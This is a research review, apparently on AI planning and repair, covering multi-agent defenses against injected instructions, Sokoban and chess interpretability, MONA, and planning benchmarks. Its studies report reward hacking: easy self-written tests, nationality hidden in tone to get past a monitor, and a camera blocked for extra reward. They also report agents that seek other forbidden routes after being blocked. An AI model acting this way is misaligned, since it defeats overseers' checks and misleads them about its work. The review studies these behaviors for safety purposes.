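| Tasks completed: unknown steps | 44% | 80% |
| Tasks completed: unknown data | 55% | 100% |
| All benign trials completed | 64.3% | 91.4% |
| Attacks blocked | 92.3% | 35.0% |

Kaer blocked far more attacks, but its task completion rate was 27 percentage points lower. Almost all of the loss came from tasks where the steps or the data were unknown. When an agent or tool failed, Kaer usually succeeded by running the subtask again.

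A better language model, gpt-5.6-terra, did not help Kaer. With that model, Kaer completed 65.7% of the benign trials, while Magentic-One completed 78.6%. Kaer solved the same eight tasks with both models and rarely completed the other six.

In five of those six tasks, the planner typically needed information that only an agent had found, such as where the data was. The failure reports leave this out on purpose, because a report that could include a location could also include an attacker's instructions. The agents that see the problem cannot change the plan themselves. Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads everything, completed these tasks with the same language model, so Kaer's planner did not fail for lack of general knowledge about what actions do.

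The sixth task is to summarize a month's customer complaints, which are split between a mailbox and a document store. The first plan did not cover all the sources, but every subtask in it succeeded. Since Kaer replans only after a reported failure, it never repaired this plan.

Unnoticed failures were more common with a third model, deepseek-v4-pro, with which Kaer completed 29 of 70 benign trials. In about a third of the failed trials that gave wrong results, every agent had reported success. Mallick and colleagues then added a check in which a language model compares each result with the instruction and, if the result is inadequate, issues one of the existing failure reports. Kaer completed 38 trials with this check, so even an executor that leaves all repairs to others has to recognize failures.

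### How much the seven operators restrict

The seven operators are not the only cause of the lower completion rate. Mallick and colleagues also tested a version of Kaer that has the same operators, policy check and repair budget but lets agents explain failures in their own words. On gpt-5.6-sol, this version completed 74.3% of benign trials, compared with 64.3% for the standard version, but it blocked only 75.7% of attacks. On gpt-5.6-terra, it completed 60.0% of benign trials against the standard version's 65.7%.

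This comparison measures the effect of the fixed failure reports. No version let the planner rewrite plans freely while keeping the rest of Kaer the same. Even with free-text reports, Kaer completed 17 percentage points fewer trials than Magentic-One on gpt-5.6-sol. The operators may account for some of that gap, but so may the policy check, the repair budget, or the fact that Magentic-One reads successful results as well as failure reports.

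The operators may restrict the planner very little. Mallick and colleagues concede that a sequence of operators "could still rebuild an arbitrary plan". The planner could remove every unfinished subtask with Prune, add new ones with Insert and connect them with Rewire. The repair budget does not prevent this, because it counts failures, not the operators used in each repair.

The policy check therefore sets the limits on what a repaired plan can contain. It restricts which agents may use which capabilities and who may receive their results, but it does not test whether the plan still serves the user's request. A designer who wanted more protection could write stricter policies, such as requiring human approval for irreversible actions.

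Kaer's operators are also not a small set of actions in the sense of de Haan and colleagues, because the operators are not fully specified. Revise-directive and Insert accept an instruction in ordinary language, and each new instruction can be a new action, so nobody could list everything that Insert might add.

### Fixing the permitted paths in advance

Mallick and colleagues also tested ControlValve, which limits the plan before execution begins. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a language model first writes a graph of the permitted sequences of calls to agents, along with rules in ordinary language about when each call is acceptable. During execution, every call must match the graph, which a program can check exactly. A language model then judges whether the call follows the rules. If the graph or the rules are too loose,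 they stay loose for the whole task.

When a call fails these checks, ControlValve can choose another agent, but only along a permitted path. On gpt-5.6-sol, it completed 54.3% of benign trials and blocked 69.8% of attacks, worse than Kaer on both measures. It did particularly badly in trials with failing agents and tools, completing 48% compared with Kaer's 92%.

ControlValve adds its graph and rules to Magentic-One's orchestrator, and Mallick and colleagues also ran it without the rules. These results come closer than Kaer's to showing the cost of a single restriction:

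| Benign trials completed | gpt-5.6-sol | gpt-5.6-terra | deepseek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 91.4% | 78.6% | 84.3% |
| With the graph | 75.7% | 68.6% | 55.7% |
| With the graph and rules | 54.3% | 34.3% | 54.3% |

Fixing the permitted sequences of agents lowered performance by 10 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. The graph alone also gave little protection on gpt-5.6-sol, raising the share of blocked attacks from 35.0% to 42.2%.

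Mallick and colleagues considered two ways to make ControlValve more flexible. Its designers could try to anticipate every agent and step that a task might need, but the resulting policy would permit so much that it would hardly restrict anything. Or ControlValve could write a new policy whenever it replans, but then the agents' outputs would influence the rules meant to constrain them. Designers of universal plans face much the same choice, as Ginsberg pointed out.

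CaMeL, a related defense, writes a whole program in advance, so later data can select among its branches but cannot add new ones. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that a version for several cooperating agents completed fewer tasks than an unprotected system, but the gap tended to shrink as the language models improved.

### What happens when a system blocks a step

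A restriction on plans must specify what happens when the next step is not allowed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing limits on language-model agents. Most of the enforcement systems block the step or abort the task. One exception, Agent-C, replaces a forbidden tool call with a permitted one. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. None of the systems could write a permitted replacement for a longer stretch of the plan.

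Blocking alone can leave an agent stuck. In one study that Dantas and colleagues discuss, a monitor blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions by agents handling customer-service tasks. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules, because they kept trying other forbidden routes to the same goal. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as very low because it comes from one study of two models. If the finding holds more widely, an executor may treat a limit on its authority much like any other obstacle, as Soares would expect.

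*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system, has a language model write a plan with branches, which a program then tries to prove consistent with a set of formal rules. During execution, a monitor checks every tool call against the same rules. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look for an alternative in the remaining steps of the approved plan.

Soteria has a strict mode, which permits only the steps in the plan, and a guided mode, which permits any step that breaks no rule. Suppose a customer asks an airline agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, but the plan covers only the cancellation. The agent can look up the second reservation only in guided mode, because the lookup breaks no rule but isn't in the plan.

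The main results are for guided mode, in which the agents broke no rules across 207 tasks and four language models. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. The plan alone did not ensure compliance. Before He and colleagues added the monitor, agents with checked plans broke at least one rule in 20% of airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and in 42% with Gemini 3 Flash. As in Kaer, a separate check limited what the agents could do. That check covers only the rules that people have written down, of which the airline had 24.

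The checks can be simpler when the limits are physical. *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) describes a drone whose language model plans a flight as a list of calls to a fixed set of tools. The system calls the model again only if a tool fails, and only a limited number of times. A separate program changes any target altitude outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted one. It also cancels movements beyond a set boundary and reports them to the planner as failures. The results so far are preliminary and come only from simulations.

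### Keeping the repair local

Another way to narrow repair is to limit which part of the plan it may change. *Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called Task-Decoupled Planning. One component divides a task into subtasks and records which depend on which. For each subtask, a planner and an executor see only the information relevant to it. If something goes wrong, the planner changes only that subtask's plan.

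Li and colleagues compared Task-Decoupled Planning with ReAct, a common method in which an agent chooses one step at a time based on everything that has happened so far. With the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, Task-Decoupled Planning answered 73% of a set of research questions correctly, against 72% for ReAct, and scored 56 against 58 in a simulated science laboratory. With GPT-4o, it did worse on the questions (69% against 73%) and better in the laboratory (53 against 51). It also used up to 82% fewer tokens, the units of text that language models process. Local repair saved a lot of computation without consistently reducing performance.

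However, some of the system's repairs are not local. After each batch of subtasks, a component called Self-Revision may rewrite or remove unfinished subtasks, or add new ones. Someone who approved the original list could not rely on it staying the same. Li and colleagues aimed for efficiency and reliability and did not test whether local repair makes agents safer.

*Plan-and-Patch* (2026) describes a different division of labor. The executor follows the plan strictly. When the plan fails, the executor selects the part to change and explains the problem, and the planner rewrites only that part. The executor does not have to invent new steps, but it must understand how the plan works, because a failure may appear at a different step from the one that caused it. In the tests, every repaired plan restarted from the beginning, which avoids the problem of repairing a plan that has been partly carried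 out.

### Repairs that change one item

Travel plans provide a more direct comparison between small repairs and complete replanning. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, took 500 itineraries in which a flight, hotel or attraction had become unavailable. In 375 of them, a valid repair was possible. They tested three methods:

- **Full replanning.** A language model extracts the traveler's requirements, and a constraint solver produces a new itinerary.
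- **Hierarchical repair.** A program without a language model replaces a small part of the itinerary and moves on to larger parts if that fails.
- **Editing.** A language model may only add, replace or delete items, with at most two rounds of planning.

With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model, the results were as follows.

| Method | Repairable itineraries fixed | Average changes per repair | Original items kept |
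|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | 96.0% | 6.6 | 65% |
| Hierarchical repair | 95.7% | 1.0 | 93% |
| Editing | 83.7% | 1.0 | 93% |

Editing fixed 314 itineraries and hierarchical repair fixed 359, but the small repair vocabulary was probably not the main reason for the difference. Hierarchical repair made only one change to each itinerary it fixed, so at least 45 of the 61 itineraries that editing failed to fix had a single-change repair that the language model did not find.

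A very small set of repairs can thus be enough to fix nearly all failures of one kind. But the conditions were favorable, because the methods knew exactly what had become unavailable and could usually replace it with something similar. In Cintra, the obstacles were hidden and often required new steps. When several bookings failed at once, full replanning with Gemini succeeded most often.

The other 125 itineraries had no valid repair, and the correct response was to report that. Gemini recognized all of them, both when replanning and when editing. Qwen 3.8 Flash recognized only 48% when editing. A narrow executor is supposed to hand back the failures it cannot fix, so it also has to identify them.

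### Repairs that add steps

Several systems that correct plans before execution limit the steps a repair may add, and an executor could use the same methods. In *GNNVerifier* (2026), a language model may make only a limited number of edits, each from a fixed set of operations, and it receives lists of candidate tools that it may add or substitute at each point. This method is closer to the small sets of actions in the proofs than Kaer's operators are, because it limits both the number of edits and their content.

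*GAVEL* (2026) derives added steps from a world model. If a robot cannot grasp an object because it is too far away, the repair program adds a step to go there. If the object is in a closed container, the program adds steps to go to the container and open it. When no such edit applies, the problem goes back to a language model.

Each of these edits is simple, but the program can apply them repeatedly. With enough such rules, a warehouse robot could work backward from the locked door, finding that unlocking it requires the key, that taking the key requires an empty gripper, and so on until it had put together the steps of the trip to the office. Working backward from unmet conditions is a way of planning. GAVEL's budget does not rule this out, because it limits calls to the language model but allows several automatic edits between them.

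*Training the Orchestrator* (2026) lists five repair routines that work without a language model. One tries different objects in an action, for example when the plan mixes up two boxes. Another changes the order of actions. A third removes redundant actions, and a fourth cuts everything after the plan reaches its goal. These four depend on predicting what actions do, so they support step 2 of the argument, but they never add an action to the plan. The fifth fills gaps between valid parts of the plan and is the only one that calls a planner, the general-purpose program Fast Downward. An executor with just the first four routines could correct many mistakes in an approved plan, but it could not add a trip to fetch a key.

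## Experiments on how far ahead trained systems look

Kaer's designers wrote its seven repair operators, so they know what changes it can make. Designers have less control over how far ahead a neural network executor looks, because it learns how to choose actions during training. A network trained only to act well might follow habits, use stored estimates like those in LRTA*, or work out its own plans. Researchers have examined networks that solve puzzles and play chess to find out which they do.

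### Reading a plan inside a network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Like STRIPS planning, the game is PSPACE-complete. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network that learns Sokoban by trial and error. It has no separate world model or search program, but it rivals systems that have both.

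Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether DRC plans internally. They count a system as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. This definition is close to the combination of prediction and search in step 4 of the argument.

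Bush and colleagues first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that each read one kind of information from a network's internal activity. DRC keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of its three layers. One probe used these numbers to predict the direction, if any, in which the player would next push a box off that square. Another used them to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Across a whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with a gap.

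A probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network might not use it. An intervention tests this by changing the internal activity and checking whether the behavior changes accordingly. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. DRC normally chose the short route. The researchers then added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long one. The table shows how often DRC then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random patterns of similar strength instead.

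| Layer changed | Player's route | With random patterns | Box's route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effect is weaker in ordinary levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar interventions on a network of the same design, tested on difficult standard levels. Changing the planned direction of a box changed its actual direction in 49% of cases, but changing the player's planned direction worked in only 7%. Interventions on boxes often failed when the new direction would have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three other directions and counted a case as a success if any of them worked, the success rates rose to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the player.

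The plan extends far ahead. A probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. By comparison, the warehouse robot's trip to the office takes only eight new actions.

The network can also recover from disruptions, although nobody gave it a repair routine. Bush and colleagues show examples of it planning in levels where walls appear and disappear, even though its training included no such levels. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced their network onto a worse plan and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed it.

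### Extra time to think

If DRC builds its plans gradually, extra time should improve them. Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 more rounds of internal computation. With each round, the plan read by the probes more closely matched what the network eventually did. During training, DRC began to solve more levels with extra time around when the probes could first read its plans.

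In the 2024 experiments, giving the network six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, largely by preventing hasty mistakes. In levels that it could solve only with extra time, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

The network also learned to gain planning time on its own. Early in a level, the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Each step reduces the reward, but the plan improves faster during these circles than at comparable moments. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the player stand still for the first six steps, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. Limiting how much an executor can compute before each action might therefore not limit its planning much, as long as it can take harmless actions while it keeps planning.

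### How the network builds its plan

A network could have a plan without searching for one, by producing a single plan out of habit and then following it. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their network did not search, because they found no sign that it held several plans at once or estimated the value of each.

A year later, much of the same team traced the mechanism and found something closer to search. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, report that 59 of the network's 96 channels store routes. (A channel holds one number for each square.) One channel, for example, is active on squares from which a box will move right. The network builds a route as follows:

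1. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. It extends these marks square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so that another route can take its place.
4. If two routes for the same box remain, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four more networks they trained separately.

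The network can extend a route to the right only if it in effect predicts that a box pushed right will end up one square further right. It has therefore learned part of a world model, as step 2 would suggest. It also compares alternatives, as step 3 would suggest. But it does this by spreading marks across a grid, a method with no obvious way to represent that a key opens a door. Even if an intervention shows that a network relies on a plan in one game, the network may be unable to search in any other.

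According to the 2025 analysis, some of the earlier interventions were weak because the probes relied partly on channels that only correlate with the plan. Directly changing the route channels redirected the player in 53% of cases, compared with 21% using the probe.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network is a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that pursues a learned goal through its own internal reasoning. Its goal differs slightly from the one in training. The training reward penalized every step, but the network's stored routes contain no measure of length. The network takes whichever route connects first, which is usually the shorter one, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. The difference is harmless here, but it is a small example of Soares's point that a system's target can differ from the one its developers intended.

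AI agents have since reproduced many of the findings by Bush and colleagues. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of language-model agents a trained Sokoban network and the research question but not the results. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of 11 findings. They were better at reading the network's plans than at changing them, and they did not discover that it searches from both ends. This is only modest confirmation, because Chung also worked on the original study and the language models may have encountered it in training.

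Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a DRC network that plays a small version of Pac-Man, and in a different kind of network that plays Sokoban. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Strong chess without a search program

Chess programs traditionally search through many possible continuations before each move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play without this search. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. The 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained networks to predict these estimates. To play, the network predicts the chance of winning after each of the legal moves,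 usually about 30, and the program plays the move with the highest prediction.

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The team also held a tournament among programs:

| Program | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
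| Stockfish, with the time limit used for the training data | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

A rating difference of 412 points means Stockfish would be expected to score about 91% against the network that learned from it. The network can't have reached this level by memorizing positions, since almost every game soon leads to positions that were not in the training data.

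This is a large-scale version of the stored estimates in Korf's algorithm, with Stockfish searching in advance. An executor trained on a planner's evaluations would still do worse than the planner in some situations, as one would expect from the limits on small, fast universal plans. Ruoss and colleagues did not establish whether their network also looks ahead internally.

### Lookahead inside a chess network

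Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's move-choosing network looks ahead when it runs without the search program. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network could solve and a weaker version could not. Each puzzle has one best line of play: a move, the opponent's reply, and a follow-up move.

The researchers made a small change to each position that altered the best move, then copied the network's activity on one square from the changed position into the original. Copying the activity on the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect. In one layer, the average effect was enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The network was therefore using information about a move that it would not make until its next turn.

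Further experiments identified a connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting this connection, a single number, to zero had an effect large enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy. Jenner and colleagues chose positions where lookahead was likely, and they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

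Cruz (2025) extended this result in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finding that Leela processes information about the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves. The signal from the seventh move was weak, and that move seems to be near the limit of how far Leela looks ahead. The strength of the lookahead depends heavily on the type of position. In puzzles with two good lines of play, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network choose the other, so it considers alternatives.

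In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that Leela's lookahead does not always determine its move. They read off the move the network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, it would have chosen the right move at an earlier layer, but its final output was wrong. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The network showed the same signs of lookahead as in puzzles it solved, though they were somewhat weaker.

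The late layers seem to bias the network toward safe play, but the right move often sacrificed a piece. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the failed puzzles. An overseer who tested only an executor's behavior could therefore underestimate how far ahead it can look. A small change inside the network, or perhaps further training, might bring out an ability that those tests missed.

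### Evidence from language models

Many proposed executors are language models, whose tasks are less clearly defined than chess. Jenner and colleagues chose chess partly because people know how to write chess programs by hand, and so know what kind of reasoning to look for. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues noted that studies of simpler planning tasks, including block-stacking by language models, had often looked for representations of the current state or of particular concepts rather than whole plans. Their 2025 paper adds that detailed explanations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, hold only for the prompts researchers analyzed. The account of the Sokoban network, which is based on its connections, applies to any input.

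Overrides like Leela's also occur in language models. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which researchers could read a correct answer from a model's middle layers, but later layers replaced it after the model had seen false examples or because the model tended to agree with the user. These studies concern answers to questions, so they don't show how far ahead a language model plans.

Planning is also easier to learn in a game than in open-ended repair. The rules of Sokoban and chess never change, the whole board is visible, success is unambiguous, and networks can practice on an enormous number of examples. The warehouse robot may face a kind of failure that never came up in training and be unable to see what caused it.

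### Training each step on approval

A designer might try to keep lookahead short by changing what training rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose one such method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It is meant to prevent multi-step "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favors actions that lead to high rewards later, whether or not anyone understands why they do. It trains a system to choose the action that maximizes

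reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term with a judgment by an overseer:

reward now + overseer's approval of this action

The overseer can consider the future when deciding what to approve, but must not wait to see how things turn out. Ordinary training could teach the warehouse robot to put the box down and leave because this eventually led to more deliveries, whereas MONA would teach it to do so only if the overseer could see why putting the box down was useful. MONA therefore doesn't rule out long repairs such as the trip to the office, but it doesn't reward a long strategy whose steps make no sense to the overseer.

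Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two methods in three environments. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered little of the task. With ordinary training, it learned to write simple tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward but better code.

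In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly, while finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. With MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

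The third environment was a simple grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. An agent trained with a long horizon blocked the camera with one box and then got reward for pushing both into the hole. A MONA agent pushed in a single box.

The researchers also used the grid to vary the horizon and the accuracy of the overseer's judgments. With accurate approval, the agent needed no lookahead in its training signal. With less accurate approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but too long a horizon brought back the trick with the camera.

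### The cost of giving up outcomes

MONA works only if approval is independent of results. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers approved each summary according to how well a fixed copy of the model then decided the loan. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. This complicates training an executor, because the most obvious way to judge a repair is to see whether it worked.

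MONA also sacrifices good strategies that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. They developed MONA for much more capable systems, whose bad behavior people might fail to detect. They don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they considered monitoring and correcting bad behavior sufficient for those.

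Tricks that take a single step remain possible. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognized the expected tests and returned stored answers. The designer has to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, but a very capable executor might do serious damage even in a small step. It would also have an incentive to make its actions look better to the overseer than they are.

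### A short training horizon does not prevent planning

MONA limits the time horizon of the training signal, which is different from limiting how far ahead the trained system can look. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one token at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs. They say that a MONA agent might know how to carry out a multi-step trick, but training would give it no incentive to do so. Their experiments measured what the agents did, not whether the agents could have planned further ahead for some other purpose.

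Leela shows how lookahead can arise from a training signal about single moves. Sandmann and colleagues explain that the part of the network that chooses moves learned, one position at a time, to match a search program's preferences. The network nevertheless developed internal lookahead, perhaps because this helped it predict what the search would prefer. Another part of the network learned to predict the game's winner, which may also have contributed. The search program's role resembled that of MONA's farsighted overseer, so an executor trained to earn such an overseer's approval might also learn to look ahead, because doing so would help it predict what the overseer would approve.

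MONA therefore gives little support to the reply that an executor can be kept from looking far ahead. Instead, it removes one reason for a capable executor to pursue long strategies that its overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the executor may have other reasons. For instance, if its developers succeed in giving it a stable character, it may pursue tricks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

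## Measurements of planning, execution and repair in language models

Researchers know less about how language models plan internally than about how Sokoban networks do, but they have measured how well many language models perform. If fixing failures takes the same abilities as planning, a model that plans badly should also repair badly. But if repair takes different abilities, an executor could be good at it without being a second planner.

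### PlanBench

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a set of tests of planning and related skills. In the plan generation test, a language model is given the possible actions and one solved example, then writes a plan for a new problem. A program checks whether the plan works. In the replanning test, the prompt also includes an existing plan and describes an unexpected event partway through its execution. In Blocks World, this event always moves a block from the hand to the top of another block. The model has to write a plan that reaches the goal from there.

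In a third test, the model receives a state and a series of actions and must predict the resulting state. The table shows how many of 600 Blocks World problems two early models got right in each test.

| Test | InstructGPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | 41 | 206 |
| Replanning | 40 | 289 |
| Predicting the result of actions | 4 | 191 |

All three scores rose from one model to the next. But GPT-4 was better at almost everything, so the rise does not show that any of these skills depends on another. The replanning test also accepts any plan that works, so a model can ignore the old plan and treat the new state as an ordinary planning problem. GPT-4 may have scored higher at replanning simply because some of the blocks were already in place.

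GPT-4 replanned successfully more often than it predicted correctly, which seems to count against step 2 of the argument. However, the prediction test required it to give the complete final state, and a plan can succeed even if the model is wrong about some of the blocks.

Valmeekam and colleagues also replaced the names of objects and actions with misleading words or random strings, a change that would not affect an ordinary planning program. GPT-4's score for plan generation fell from 34% to 4% with misleading words and to 2% with random strings, so much of its apparent planning ability had depended on familiar words.

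### Planning without repair

Newer models score close to the maximum on PlanBench. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four PlanBench problem sets, two of them with disguised names, and GPT-5-mini averaged 77%.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems. PlanBench's Blocks World problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions, while theirs have up to 477 blocks and can need more than 1,000 actions. They wrote 360 new problems in eight domains so that the models could not have seen the answers. They also ran Scorpion Maidu, a planning program that won a track of the 2023 planning competition, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

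| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

In four of the domains, Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognized the domain from its structure despite the random names, so it may have remembered a suitable method. In the other four, which it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer problems with random names than with normal ones. Memory therefore explains little of its performance.

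An executor built on a model like this is already a capable planner, whether or not its repairs require it to be one. How much planning a repair needs matters mainly to designers willing to use a weaker or more specialized model as the executor.

### A better planner that repairs worse

Neither of these studies measured replanning. *Plan-and-Patch* provides more recent scores for both skills, from two language models of the same size. One is autoregressive, meaning it writes from left to right. The other is a diffusion model, which starts with blanks and fills them in using the text on both sides. Neither had special training for the benchmark, a set of travel and scheduling problems called Natural Plan.

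| Task | Autoregressive model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Write a whole plan | 48.6% | 33.0% |
| Replace a missing part of a plan | 27.0% | 53.7% |

The model that was better at planning was worse at repair. But the repair tasks were unusual, because the researchers created them by deleting part of a correct plan. All the remaining steps were right, and the model was given the location of the gap and roughly how long the replacement should be. The diffusion model's advantage also came mostly from trip planning. The result shows that fitting new steps between fixed ones depends on more than planning ability, but not that a poor planner can recover from an unfamiliar failure.

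The gap was much smaller after the researchers trained both models to plan and repair in two simulated environments, ALFWorld (household tasks) and TextCraft (making objects from ingredients). The models then differed by at most three percentage points at planning. They were equally close at repair when a judge that could see a correct plan chose which part of the failed plan to replace.

In early trials, the researchers trained models to plan first and to repair afterwards. The extra training left their repairs about as good as before but made their plans much worse, mainly because the models stopped following the required format. Repairs also succeeded less often when the executor, rather than the judge, had to find the fault and choose which part to replace. The success rate fell by 12 points for the diffusion model and 9 for the autoregressive one. In that setup, the autoregressive model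 repaired 30.6% of failed plans on TextCraft and the diffusion model 24.5%.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated execution by giving models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. Each model received a dictionary that assigned common words numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, it received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words were the plan, so the model never had to decide what to do next.

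Small errors matter a great deal in long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects itself, it has an even chance of completing

ln 0.5 / ln *p*

steps without a mistake. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%.

Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its running total was still right after 15 turns in fewer than half of the trials. A constant accuracy of about 95% per step would produce this result, but accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made, even at the same turn. An executor that has to recover from its own mistakes may also be more prone to new ones.

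Models that reason at length before they answer did not have this problem. They could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. DeepSeek-V3, which did not reason this way, failed at four steps, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100.

A model can therefore know what to do and still fail to do it reliably. Larger models also kept performing the task reliably for longer than smaller ones, although it required no additional knowledge or planning. So planning and execution can both improve as models grow, even if neither depends on the other.

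### Executors that depart from the plan

A model that has written a plan may not follow it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had language models declare which of four kinds of plan they would use:

- **Predefined:** write the whole plan and follow it without changes.
- **Sequential:** carry out one step at a time and revise the rest when necessary.
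- **Hierarchical:** divide the task into subgoals and hand them to separate workers.
- **Search:** carry out several candidate plans independently and keep the best result.

In one condition, the plan went to a general-purpose ReAct executor, which could read it but did not have to follow it. In another, a program sent the task to an executor built for the declared kind of plan. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

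| Condition | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct without a plan | 44% | 38% |
| ReAct with the declared plan | 48% | 36% |
| Executor matched to the declared kind | 72% | 42% |
| Best single kind, used for every task | 92% | 44% |

Ignoring the model's declaration and using the same kind of executor for every task produced the largest gains, from 48% to 92% and from 36% to 44%. Matching the executor to the declaration achieved about half of that gain on ALFWorld and most of it on SWE-bench. The models' choices suited individual tasks no better than the same choices shuffled across tasks.

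Search did best on ALFWorld, but it gets several attempts at each task. To check how much the extra attempts explained, Oota and colleagues ran ReAct three times per task and had the same judge pick the best run. Search still did 12 to 38 percentage points better, depending on the model. The hierarchical executor, which does not choose among several complete attempts, reached 84% with DeepSeek-V4. Both the extra attempts and the structure seem to have helped.

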